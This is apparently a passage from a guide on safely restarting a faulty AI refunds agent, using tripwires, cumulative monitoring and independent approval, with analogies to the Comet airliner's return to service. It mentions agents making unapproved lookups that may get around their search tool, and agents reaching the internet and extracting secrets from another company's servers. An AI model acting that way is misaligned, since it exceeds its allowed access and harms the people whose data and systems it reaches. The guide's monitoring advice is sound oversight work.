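The retailer's first group could be unrepresentative too. If an attacker uses three accounts and the retailer restarts the agent for a random 3% of customers, there is a 91% chance that the group includes none of those accounts. The retailer would also learn little about a fault that appears only in gift returns if nobody in the group returned a gift. The retailer should deliberately include the kinds of sessions that caused trouble before, and replay the suspicious accounts' old sessions with invented customer records.

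### Watching for the old signal

The tripwire should go off if the original behavior returns by any route. After the July 7 restart, OpenAI's agents reached the internet more than three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. An alarm for any unapproved internet access could have prevented the intrusion even if it had taken a day to stop the agents. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

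The deployer should count the refunds agent's attempts at needless lookups using the database's own log, because the agent may have found a way around the search tool.

A healthy agent would make about four such attempts a week in a group of 300 sessions a day, so a single attempt shouldn't stop it. It would have four sessions with an attempt in one day only about once in 300 days. An unrepaired agent, still making attempts in 0.38% of sessions, would take about 35 days on average to have such a day. The tripwire can therefore catch a sudden surge, but the engineers need the running total to detect a smaller problem. As the group grows, they can return to the cumulative sum they used to detect the original rise.

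### Who approves, and when to look again

The retailer needs an approver who doesn't run the agent, since the agent's owner has the most to gain from a quick restart. However, people outside the airline and the manufacturer also approved the Comet's return to service. The Air Registration Board and the Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, both supported it, and Lord Brabazon sat on both boards.

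The Air Safety Board acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba crash. It still recommended normal service without special restrictions because "everything humanly possible" had been done. But people's hard work didn't show that they had fixed the right thing.

The approver should ask what will happen if every repair so far has missed the cause. For the Comet, another aircraft could break up in flight. The refunds agent could lose up to $30,000 and expose up to 300 customers' details on its first day. The retailer may still decide that this is too much, but it can decide without guessing which repair worked.

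The approver also needs to know what evidence is still to come. When Comet flights resumed, crews were still searching for wreckage off Elba. By the end of August they had recovered about 70% of the aircraft by weight, far more than anyone had expected in March. The retailer may be waiting for its provider to check the serving logs, or for gift season to end. It should list this evidence at the restart and review it after 30 days, or sooner if important evidence arrives. If the cause is still unknown by then, the limits should stay in place.

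If the anomaly returns during that time, the failed repairs will help the investigation. After the second Comet crash, investigators turned to fatigue in the cabin partly because the earlier modifications seemed to have ruled out many other causes. The retailer can get the same kind of evidence from a small group of refunds if its engineers recorded everything they changed before the restart.
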